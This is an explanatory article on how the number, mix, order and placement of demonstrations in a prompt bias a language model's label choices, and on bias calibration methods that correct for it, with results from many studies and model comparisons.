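# How examples in the prompt bias a language model's choices, and how calibration corrects them

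## How a language model chooses between answers after seeing examples

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to pick up a task from a few worked examples, or demonstrations, in its prompt, without any change to the model itself. For example, a company that wants to sort customer reviews into Positive and Negative can give the model a handful of reviews with their answers, followed by a new review for it to label. The demonstrations also bias the model towards some answers regardless of the new review's content. This bias depends on how many demonstrations have each answer and which demonstrations come last. The model also favours answer words that are common in ordinary text. Researchers have proposed many ways to remove these biases, most of them called calibration.

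### Reading an answer off the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any given text it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, tens of thousands of them, as the possible next one. To write a sentence, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Sorting a case into one of a few fixed answers can take a single step of this process. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied OpenAI's GPT-3 with prompts of this kind (the last review here is a new one):

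```
Input: Subpar acting.
Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film.
Sentiment: Positive
Input: Slow start, decent ending.
Sentiment:
```

The prompt ends where the answer should go. Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.42 of coming next and "Negative" 0.28, with the remaining 0.30 spread over words such as "Mixed" or "Good". Only the two labels are valid answers, so the researcher drops the other words and rescales the labels' probabilities to add up to one. "Positive" then has 0.60 and "Negative" 0.40, so the answer is "Positive".

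Besides the test case, such a prompt has a format, a set of demonstrations and an order. The format is the template, here the words "Input:" and "Sentiment:" and the line breaks, sometimes with an instruction on top. Zhao and colleagues treat the order as a separate component because the model processes text from left to right. Putting "Beautiful film" before "Subpar acting" changes the model's internal state by the time it reaches the new review, though a human reader would see the same information. This prompt structure has changed little since GPT-3. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models with an instruction, a numbered list of five sentiment grades, 25 demonstrations and a test sentence.

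Reading label probabilities is harder when labels span several tokens. A bank's message sorter may have the labels "card_arrived" and "card_declined", which start the same way, so the next token alone cannot distinguish them. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) arrange the labels as a tree of tokens and run the model at each fork to compute each complete label's probability.

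A more serious problem arises with models trained to follow instructions and converse. Such a model may open with "Sure" or a refusal, and the label with the highest probability at the first token may not be the answer it goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two on multiple-choice questions and found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers. The probabilities were most doubtful on sensitive questions that the model was likely to refuse. Label probabilities are therefore a good measure of a model's choice only when it answers with the bare label.

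### The choice as a sum

With two labels, a single number holds the whole choice:

log-odds = ln( P(Positive) / P(Negative) )

For the review above, the log-odds are ln(0.60 / 0.40), or about 0.41. The model chooses Positive when the log-odds are above zero and Negative when they are below; at zero, the two labels are equally likely. With more than two labels, one serves as the reference, and the log-odds of each other label are calculated against it.

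Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to take the number apart. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds are the sum of two terms:

log-odds = ln( P(review | Positive, prompt) / P(review | Negative, prompt) ) + ln( P(Positive | prompt) / P(Negative | prompt) )

The term containing the review, the part due to the case, measures how much better the review fits the label Positive than the label Negative. The other term, the offset, does not contain the review. It is the model's lean from its training and from the format, demonstrations and order of the prompt. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) treat this bias as a probability for each label given the prompt alone. They point out that dividing the model's answer probabilities by these bias probabilities is the same as subtracting the logarithms.

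Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 the two demonstrations above, followed by the string "N/A" in place of a review. "N/A" contains nothing to judge, but the model still put 61.8% on Positive, which is 0.48 in log-odds. If 0.48 is the offset, subtracting it from the invented review's 0.41 gives −0.07. The review would then be mildly negative, and the Positive verdict would have come from the prompt rather than the review.

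The assumption that the prompt adds the same constant to every case worked well for another sentiment prompt. Zhao and colleagues plotted GPT-3's probability of Positive for 25 reviews and found that the positive and negative reviews were fairly well separated, but not at the usual threshold of 0.50. Raising the threshold to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. This is equivalent to subtracting the same constant, about 0.75, from every log-odds value. However, finding the best threshold required labelled reviews, which someone relying on two demonstrations does not have.

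Demonstrations change the offset, which is the model's lean towards one label. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) inserted one more demonstration into a fixed set and estimated the offset before and after, using many different insertions on four two-label tasks. Among inserted demonstrations with the same label, those whose label the model had given a lower probability beforehand moved the offset further towards that label. A demonstration that the model would have labelled correctly anyway moves the offset little. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same kind of sum for a broader question, whether a model adopts a persona that the demonstrations suggest. It models the log-odds of the persona as a starting preference plus the evidence from the demonstrations, and that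 evidence weakens in proportion to the number of labels that do not fit the persona.

Still, the division into case and offset is a working model. Bayes' rule guarantees the sum, but it does not guarantee that the part due to the case stays the same when someone rearranges the prompt. There is good reason to expect it to change, because demonstrations are meant to teach the task, and learning the task means judging reviews differently. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, allow for this by writing the gap between the model's log-odds and the correct ones as a shift that is the same for every query plus a discrepancy that depends on the query. In their example of a case where the discrepancy dominates, a model that gets only 30% of two-label cases right has the direction of the task backwards. Moving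 its threshold raises accuracy to 50% at best, which is no better than guessing. Also multiplying the log-odds by a negative number, which reverses the direction, raises accuracy to 80%.

The working model can be tested by comparing answers from two prompts. If the prompts differ only in their offset, every answer that changes must change in the same direction, say from Negative to Positive, and the changes must occur in the reviews whose log-odds were closest to zero. If answers change in both directions, the rearrangement also altered the judgement of individual reviews.

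### Two meanings of calibration

Zhao and colleagues took the word calibration from measuring instruments. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams when empty needs zeroing before use. Similarly, GPT-3 leans towards Positive when there is nothing to judge, and bias calibration adjusts the answer probabilities to remove this offset.

Statisticians also use "calibration" in a different sense, called confidence calibration. A forecaster is calibrated in this sense if, for example, 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence turn out right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in the group.

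Bias toward one answer and calibration error can each occur without the other. Suppose two models classify the same 100 reviews, half positive and half negative. The first answers Positive 50 times and Negative 50 times, always with 99% confidence, and gets 40 of each right. It favors neither answer, but its accuracy is only 80%, so its calibration error is 19 points. The second answers Positive 70 times and Negative 30 times, always with 80% confidence. It labels all 50 positive reviews correctly but mislabels 20 of the negative ones. Its accuracy is also 80%, which matches its confidence, so its calibration error is zero even though it favors Positive.

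The same distinction applies to real corrections. Dhar and colleagues applied one to Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini on eight classification tasks. The method estimates the prompt's bias from the demonstrations themselves, by hiding each one's answer in turn. With randomly drawn demonstrations, the average calibration error rose from 25.7% to 27.8%, with increases on six tasks and decreases on two. Methods of this family aim to improve accuracy, so this doesn't prove that the method failed at its purpose. But someone who needs trustworthy confidence figures, for instance to decide when a human should take over, cannot assume that removing the bias will provide them. Below, "calibration" without a qualifier means bias calibration.

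### Measuring how much the prompt matters

Studies of prompt sensitivity report one of two quantities. The older one is the spread of accuracy, which is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy on the same test set across many prompts. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this spread using ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten different orders, on models from half a billion to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 nano. Reordering a fixed set gave an average standard deviation of 0.0197, or about two percentage points of accuracy. Changing the set while keeping the order fixed gave a slightly higher average of 0.0225.

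The spread in a model's scores depends on how researchers decide whether an answer is correct. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) used twelve templates to vary the wording of the prompt without changing the demonstrations. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 when they were based on the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.005 when a second model read and judged the written answers. A large share of the instability in older reports may therefore come from the scoring method, at least for models that tend to give wordy answers.

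The other quantity is the flip rate, the share of cases whose predicted answer changes when only the arrangement of the prompt changes. Wang and colleagues count a flip whether or not the new answer is better. When they compare more than two arrangements, they count a case as flipped if any of them changes its answer, so a flip rate over four orders will usually be higher than one over two and the two should not be compared directly. Flips that happen by chance also need to be subtracted, because deployed models usually pick tokens partly at random. With that randomness switched on, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave different answers to 16% of test sentences when Wang and colleagues ran the identical prompt twice. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was zero.

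Accuracy can stay the same while many answers flip, because gains and losses cancel. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and reordering the demonstrations changes 200 answers from Negative to Positive. If 100 of those reviews are in fact positive and 100 negative, the model gains 100 correct answers and loses 100. Accuracy is still 80% and the spread in accuracy across the two orders is zero, but the flip rate is 20%. With more than two labels, an answer can also change from one wrong label to another without changing accuracy.

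This happens in practice, although the cleanest measurements come from changing parts of the prompt other than the demonstrations. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4.1 mini scored 81.8% and changed its answer on 20.3% of the questions. They then had the model write an answer before it saw any options, and matched that answer to an option afterwards. The share of questions on which the answer changed fell by 7.6 points, while accuracy moved by a quarter of a point, too little to distinguish from no change. Gemma-2 was steady on ARC-Challenge in the study by Hua and colleagues, but when people checked 50 of the questions by hand, its answers to seven of them were right under some templates and wrong under others.

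Wang and colleagues found a wider gap in an experiment that does involve the demonstrations. They reversed the numbering of the sentiment grades, so that 1 meant the most positive grade instead of the most negative, and relabelled the demonstrations to match. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, deleting the list that explains the numbers lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points under the normal numbering but raised the flip rate under reversal by 48.8 points. Without the list, only the demonstrations show which way the scale runs, and the model often failed to infer the direction from them. Accuracy under the normal numbering therefore understates the list's importance.

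### Actions as answers from a small set

An assistant that decides whether to call a tool, refuse a request or pass a case to a human is also choosing from a short list, so the same arithmetic can describe its choice. The log-odds of calling a tool rather than not calling it, for example, have a part due to the request and an offset due to everything else. Dhar and colleagues test their method on such choices, including whether to call a tool, whether a message is harmful, and what a customer wants, where low confidence can send the customer to a person. These choices differ from the film reviews in two ways. First, the decision may come at the end of long reasoning, so its probabilities depend on text the model has just written. Even a one-character answer can follow a lot of hidden text. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Plus generated an average of 512 hidden tokens before a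 single visible digit. Second, developers train assistants specifically on when to call tools, refuse and hand cases over, so the assistants may already lean strongly toward one option before the first demonstration appears.

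## How the mix and order of the examples shift the choice

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues tested how the order of demonstrations affects GPT-3's accuracy. They drew ten sets of four from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences split evenly between positive and negative, and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 (the full model has 175 billion) on every order of each set. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. With just two demonstrations, a complaint about a lame Disney sequel followed by praise for a quiet independent film, the model labelled 88.5% of the test reviews correctly. Reversing their order lowered accuracy to 51.3%.

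In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of the same four demonstrations, two of each label, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. The full GPT-3's accuracy varied little across orders on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the standard deviation was 7.3 points on a task of telling opinions from factual statements. Adding demonstrations raised average accuracy but did not remove the variation.

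An order that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% on the next size down. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. Their rankings of the six possible label patterns, such as Positive-Positive-Negative-Negative, also differed between models, so no simple rule about which label should come last can hold for all of them.

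In most of the failing orders, the model gave nearly all reviews the same label, although the demonstrations were balanced. A shifted offset would cause this. But when Lu and colleagues adjusted the label probabilities with the method of Zhao and colleagues, the variation between orders stayed high, even though average accuracy rose a great deal. Either the adjustment measured the offset badly, or the order also changed how the model judged individual reviews.

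### Frequent labels, late labels and common words

Zhao and colleagues counted how often GPT-3 answered Positive under different arrangements of four demonstrations. Half of the test reviews were positive, so an accurate model would have answered Positive about half of the time. When one label outnumbered the other in the prompt, GPT-3 heavily favoured it, which is majority label bias. When the numbers were equal but the last two demonstrations were Negative, it heavily favoured Negative, which is recency bias. The two biases can conflict, and recency bias can outweigh majority label bias, as when three Positives followed by one Negative led GPT-3 to answer Negative nearly 90% of the time.

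The same biases appeared when the model could answer with any word. LAMA is a set of facts with the last word missing, such as a person's place of birth. Given four demonstrations, GPT-3 repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer was among them only 24.7% of the time. It overused the answers of the last two demonstrations by 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 and 8.3 for the first two.

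Common token bias occurs even without demonstrations. With none in the prompt, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries divided equally among fourteen categories. Across the fourteen labels, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between a label word's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 chose it.

Word frequency has since proved a poor predictor of which label a model favours. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested 20 pairs of label words on five models of eight to nine billion parameters. In some cases the model collapsed, giving nearly every input the same label. One label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other in 14 of these cases, and the model favoured the more frequent word in 7, the rate expected by chance. The model's bias without any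 demonstrations was a better predictor, matching the favoured label in 33 of 45 collapsed cases. Models do have an initial bias towards some label words, but it has to be measured in the model itself rather than inferred from word frequency.

Majority label bias and recency bias together explain an odd result, that one demonstration can do worse than none. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with no demonstrations and with one, averaging the latter over five choices of demonstration:

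| Task | GPT-3 2.7B, none | GPT-3 2.7B, one | GPT-3 175B, none | GPT-3 175B, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 44.7% | 33.0% | 43.9% | 62.1% |
| Question types (TREC) | 31.0% | 24.3% | 47.4% | 57.7% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 36.0% | 25.9% | 22.0% | 79.3% |

When a prompt has only one demonstration, its label is both the majority label and the most recent one, and Zhao and colleagues found that the small model often repeated it. DBPedia has fourteen classes, so an answer switched to that label regardless of the text is right one time in fourteen. If the model learned nothing from the demonstration and a random 35% of its answers switched to that label, accuracy would fall from 36.0% to 25.9%, the drop in the table. One demonstration improved the large model's accuracy on all six classification tasks, so what it learned about the task outweighed any such loss.

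### A lean that comes from the subject matter

The text to be classified can also bias the model's choice. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, random words in place of a tweet and asked whether they were hateful or neutral. With random English words, the model showed no preference. With random words from the tweets in a hate-speech dataset, it assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the words formed no sentences and only about half of the tweets in the dataset were hateful. The same test on film reviews showed no such bias.

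Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias and illustrate it with medical notes. Most medical notes in a model's training data are about people who are ill, so the model associates the ordinary vocabulary of such notes with "sick". When asked to sort notes into "sick" and "healthy", it will then be biased towards "sick" before it processes any details specific to the patient.

This lean doesn't fit neatly into either part of the log-odds, the part due to the case or the offset. It comes from the words of the case, so a test with an empty input cannot detect it. But it is roughly the same for every tweet in the collection, so it shifts the answers as an offset would. It can also be large. A probability of 0.95 is 2.9 in log-odds, while Zhao and colleagues measured 0.48 for their two film reviews with "N/A" as the input.

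Fei and colleagues sorted 24 datasets by the strength of this lean. On the third with the strongest lean, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing, whichever demonstrations the prompt contained. Adding more demonstrations did not help either. On three tweet-classification tasks, its average score (out of 100, with every label weighted equally) was 56.0 with no demonstrations, 50.8 with eight and 53.7 with sixteen. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better on such tasks than smaller ones.

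### What demonstrations teach besides the right answers

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that replacing the labels of sixteen demonstrations with random ones hardly reduced accuracy. They tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 datasets. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. This suggests that models learn more from demonstrations than which inputs go with which labels.

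Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the demonstrations' sentences with text from an unrelated source, the scores of several models fell by 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predict the label directly from the text lost 5 to 16 points. When they removed either the inputs or the labels, so that the prompt no longer contained pairs, the models did about as badly as with no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and what format to follow, and that the model could already tell a good review from a bad one.

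That makes the biases less surprising. A model can learn the possible answers from the labels in a prompt without learning much from how they are paired with the inputs. The number and position of the labels can then influence its choice even when the pairing does not.

However, the conclusion about correct labels was too strong. Random labels are a mild test because, with two labels, half are right by chance. Min and colleagues also report that some losses were larger than the average, up to nearly 14 points for GPT-J on sentiment in financial news. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the effect of correct labels varied with the set-up, including the wordiness of the template and the size of the model.

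A harsher test reverses every label, so positive reviews are labeled Negative and negative reviews Positive. A model that fully learned the reversed rule would score 0% against the correct labels. According to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the ability to follow reversed labels emerges as models grow. The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell to about chance but not clearly below it, so they stopped following the usual meaning of the labels without learning the reversed one.

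Small models in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) stopped at the same point, following the reversed labels in about half of their answers on two sets of film reviews (51.6% on one and 52.6% on the other). The paper gives more weight to a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this rate has to be zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with just over a billion parameters did improve on relabelled tasks as demonstrations were added. The two results need not conflict, because a model can improve this way by abandoning the usual labels before it has mastered the new ones.

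*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models use the pairing of inputs and labels and can even learn new tasks from it, but that preferences from their original training persist however many demonstrations they see. Models also make more use of labels close to the new case, so recency affects what a model learns about the task as well as which label it favours.

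### How label words pass on information inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads. At every position in the text, a head divides its attention among the positions it can read and carries over information from each in proportion to its share.

An attention head called an induction head looks for earlier occurrences of the current token and copies whatever followed them. At the end of a prompt such as "Sentiment:", it would copy the labels that followed "Sentiment:" in the examples, which would favour the most frequent label regardless of what the review says. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, switched off heads in twelve models to see how much this copying matters. Accuracy depended mainly on a different type, function-vector heads,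 which compute a compact representation of the task. Many of these had started out as induction heads earlier in training, so plain copying may be a step towards the mechanism that accuracy mainly depends on.

Several lines of evidence suggest that information from the demonstrations collects at the label words. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that attend to the demonstrations' labels, and so identify the possible answers, from heads that attend to the new case and process its meaning. The first kind were more often the same across tasks.

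*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Gao and Gao studied three models of three to four billion parameters, using invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" so that the labels' ordinary meaning could not help. They switched off heads and copied internal activity between prompts that differed only in one sentence or label. In the middle layers, about twenty heads write the class of each demonstration's sentence into the position of its label, which then holds both the class and the label. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare its class with the stored classes and copy the labels that match.

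Gao and Gao describe a reader's attention with a formula from which majority label bias follows. Suppose a label whose stored class matches the new review gets e^L times the attention of one that does not. With n_P Positive and n_N Negative demonstrations, the attention to Positive labels divided by the attention to Negative labels is

(n_P / n_N) × e^L for a positive review, and (n_P / n_N) × e^(−L) for a negative one.

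Gao and Gao put a single reader's preference for the matching class, L, at 0.2 to 0.4 nats, the natural-log units used here for log-odds. If L is 0.3 and the prompt has three Positive demonstrations and one Negative, the reader gives the Positive labels together about four times as much attention as the Negative one when the review is positive, and still more than twice as much when it is negative. These ratios follow from the formula but have not yet been measured, because Gao and Gao used equal numbers of each label.

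Gao and Gao found that reader heads favour later labels, by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first to the last. About two dozen other heads, which they call brakes, push against the most recent label. Switching the brakes off nearly tripled the model's average margin in favour of the right label, but the model then leaned towards whichever label came last. Recency bias in these models is therefore the net effect of these two groups of heads. If their balance differs from model to model, a good order for one will be a bad order for another, as Lu and colleagues found.

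If enough of the examples in a prompt share a label, a model can give that label to inputs it would otherwise classify correctly. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of up to eight billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by descriptions of a dog. Accuracy on these descriptions was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels out of eight to zero with all eight. One correctly labelled "dog" demonstration raised accuracy from zero to 100% if it came last, but had no effect if it came first.

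Liu also read the intermediate layers of a small Llama model as if each were the final one. In the middle layers, the correct answer, "dog", was ahead almost every time, even with eight "cat" labels in the prompt, so the model had the information it needed. A few layers later, the labels outweighed that information and accuracy dropped to zero. When Liu copied the activity of five layers from a balanced prompt into the lopsided one, the correct answer regained 89% of the probability it had lost.

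### Models that do not read from left to right

Zhao and colleagues explained the importance of order by the model's left-to-right reading, which comes from a rule called the causal mask. In an ordinary transformer, this mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model therefore processes the first demonstration without information from the others, but can use it when processing everything later in the prompt.

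Pham, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, studied how order affects the final-layer representation from which the model computes the next token. They compared these representations across all 120 possible orders of five demonstrations. Orders that shared their first demonstration produced similar representations, and orders that shared their last one did too, but less strongly. This need not contradict recency bias, because similar representations only mean that two orders tend to lead to the same answer, whichever label that answer favours.

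To find the cause, Pham and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with and without the mask. Tokens at the start of the text had an unusually strong influence only when the mask was present. The influence of the last tokens was harder to explain. It depended on both the mask and the positional encoding, which marks each token's position, and it varied with the type of encoding. They do not fully explain the mechanism.

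Diffusion language models can help test whether order effects come from the causal mask, which makes a model read from left to right. These models start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides of each blank, so they should not show order effects if the mask is the source. Guo and Yuan compared three diffusion models with two ordinary ones, using balanced demonstrations in four arrangements and 200 test inputs for each condition. All five models showed label collapse, in which a model gives nearly every input the same label.

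How badly a model collapsed depended most on the label words. With the labels "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" at least 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions. With "strong" and "weak", all five worked normally. No arrangement of the demonstrations helped with strongly biased pairs, but for other pairs the order determined which label the models favored. When "ancient" and "modern" alternated, two diffusion models and one ordinary model answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. When all the demonstrations of one label came before those of the other, every model favored "modern" and answered "ancient" only 7% to 17% of the time.

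Some order effects ran against recency and majority label bias. An alternating prompt with an odd number of demonstrations ended on the positive label and had one more positive example than negative. Both biases should therefore have produced more positive answers than an even number did, but where the difference mattered, odd numbers produced fewer. The diffusion model iLLaDA answered "clean" (the positive label) rather than "toxic" at most 5% of the time after an odd number of demonstrations, and between 18% and 99% of the time after an even number. Llama-3, an ordinary autoregressive model, showed the same reversal with "true" and "false". Attention heads that suppress the last label too strongly could produce this pattern, though Guo and Yuan did not look for such heads.

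Order effects and a strong lean towards one label can occur without a causal mask, though the experiments of Pham and colleagues suggest that the mask may contribute to both in ordinary models. All five models receive information about position and start with biases towards certain label words, which may be enough to produce both effects.

### When following the examples is right

Leaning towards the majority label is sometimes reasonable. If three of four reviews drawn at random from a shop's inbox are positive, that is weak evidence that most reviews in the inbox are positive, and a sensible reader would take it into account when judging an ambiguous fifth review.

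The size of the right adjustment depends on the number of demonstrations. A reader who starts with no view about the share of positive reviews, and then sees p positive ones among n, should put the probability that the next is positive at (p + 1) / (n + 2). Three out of four gives 2/3, or 0.69 in log-odds. Fifteen out of twenty gives log-odds of 0.98, and the figure approaches 1.10 as demonstrations are added in the same proportion. If three quarters of the inbox really is positive, and a review's wording points slightly towards Negative, at −0.5, the total is 1.10 − 0.5 = 0.60. This means the review has a 65% probability of being positive, so Positive is the better answer. A correction that removed the lean towards Positive would make the model less accurate.

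Some evidence suggests that models make such adjustments. When Min and colleagues drew random labels in the proportions of the real data, instead of equally from all labels, the small loss in accuracy from using random labels shrank further. They suggest that adapting to the label distribution in the prompt is itself a form of learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* applied its formula for updating beliefs to a model that saw financial news with switched sentiment labels. The formula predicted how much probability the model would put on the switched label, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. The model needed many more demonstrations to adopt the switched labels than to adopt a persona, as one would expect of a learner with a firm prior belief about what the labels mean.

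Liu argues against the Bayesian reading because no rational learner would compute the right answer in its middle layers and then discard it. But a model that applied Bayes' rule could well work out the evidence from the case first and then let a strong expectation from the prompt outweigh it. Liu also cites demonstrations labelled with a mixture of nonsense words, where the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". A rational reader would also conclude from these labels that "dog" was not a permitted answer. The eight "cat" labels are better evidence for Liu's view. By the formula above, eight out of eight justifies a log-odds of ln(9), or 2.2, which a clear description of a dog should overcome.

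The base-rate argument does not justify recency bias, because order carries no information in a random sample. A rational reader would draw the same conclusion from the same four reviews in any order. Late demonstrations deserve extra weight only if the cases change over time and the prompt lists them by date. GPT-3 answered Negative nearly 90% of the time after three Positives and one Negative, which went against the base rate in the prompt. The lopsided answers that Lu and colleagues found cannot reflect base rates either, because their demonstrations were balanced.

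Common token bias is an error wherever how common a label word is has no bearing on how often the label is correct. Domain-label bias is harder to judge. If most medical notes describe sick people, favouring "sick" is reasonable for a hospital's incoming notes but wrong for a test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. The tweets Fei and colleagues used were almost evenly divided between the labels, so a probability of 0.95 for "hate" was far too high.

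Whether majority label bias is an error depends on how the developer chose the demonstrations. It was an error in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, because the test reviews were half positive and half negative whatever the prompt contained. Developers often pick demonstrations because they are clear or cover difficult cases, and the proportions of the labels then don't indicate how common each label will be in new cases. Balanced demonstrations can also give the wrong starting point. If 2% of the messages that a bank receives are fraudulent, the model should start from log-odds of about −3.9 for fraud. A prompt with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest messages implies log-odds of zero, as does any correction that makes the two labels equally likely in advance.

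## How sensitive current models and pipelines remain

Models of 2025 and 2026 still change many answers when someone rearranges their demonstrations, although their accuracy moves far less than GPT-3's did. In the broadest test, from June 2026, Wang and colleagues gave ten models from seven providers 200 film-review sentences to place on a five-grade scale, from very negative to very positive. Each prompt had 25 demonstrations, five per grade. The software always picked the most probable token, which removes deliberate randomness from the answers.

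Wang and colleagues measured flip rates for three kinds of rearrangement. For label order, they reversed the numbering of the grades and renumbered the demonstrations to match. For demonstration order, they arranged the same 25 demonstrations in four ways: two mixed orders, one from the most negative grade to the most positive, and one the other way. For placement, they put the demonstrations before the test sentence, after it, or half before and half after. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test with randomness switched on.

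| Model | Label order | Demonstration order | Placement | Label order, randomness on | Same prompt twice, randomness on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 24.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 18.0% | 61.5% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 18.0% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 10.0% | 13.5% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
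| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 30.5% | 34.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5% | 33.0% | 39.4% | 18.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 15.5% | 13.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 7.5% |

The label-order figures compare two prompts, while the figures for demonstration order and placement count a sentence as flipped if any arrangement changed its answer. Llama 4 Maverick's 33.0% combines the changes from three new orders, each compared with the starting order. Each new order changed 11% of the answers on average if the three affected entirely different sentences, or 33% if they all affected the same ones. The most disruptive order therefore changed between 11% and 33% of Llama's answers, and between 3% and 10% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

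With only 200 sentences, the margins of error are also wide. The 95% confidence interval for demonstration order runs from 27% to 40% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 7% to 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two models clearly differ, but many of the models between them cannot be ranked with confidence.

Wang and colleagues report that all thirty flip rates are significantly above zero, but this is a weak test because one flipped sentence out of 200 would have been enough to pass it. They also made a more demanding comparison with chance flips. With randomness on, reversing the label order changed significantly more answers than running the same prompt twice for six of the ten models. For the other four (the two DeepSeek models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Grok 4.3), the difference was too small to tell apart from noise. They made this comparison only for label order, so we don't know how far the effect of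 demonstration order would stand out from the noise in, for example, a deployed DeepSeek model.

More capable models did not consistently flip less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less than the cheaper Flash-Lite in every column, but DeepSeek V4 Pro flipped slightly more than DeepSeek V4 Flash. Hidden reasoning does not explain the differences either. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, the two models least affected by demonstration order, both generated more than a hundred hidden tokens before answering, but so did Grok 4.3 and the DeepSeek models, which flipped on about 30% of sentences.

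### Demonstrations before or after the question

The largest figure in the table, 61.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, comes from changing the placement of the demonstrations. Putting them all after the test sentence also lowered this model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The prompt then ends with the answer to a different sentence, and the model has to fill in a blank that appeared 25 demonstrations earlier. Few developers would write a classification prompt this way, so the placement column is less relevant to everyday use than the demonstration-order column.

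Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, also tested more ordinary positions. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, followed by a user message. They put five demonstrations at the start or end of the system prompt, or before or after the question in the user message, and tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, average accuracy was 68.9%, 69.5% and 68.7% for the three positions before the question, and 45.2% for the position after it.

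Cobbina and Zhou found that placing demonstrations early in the prompt worked best on average, but no position was best for every model and task, so they advise users to test placement rather than rely on a default. Their MMLU results do support putting demonstrations before the question. Models did significantly worse with demonstrations after the question than with them in the three earlier positions, which did not differ significantly from each other. Without demonstrations the models averaged 33.6%, which is low for models of this size. Some of the shortfall probably comes from answers in the wrong format rather than wrong answers.

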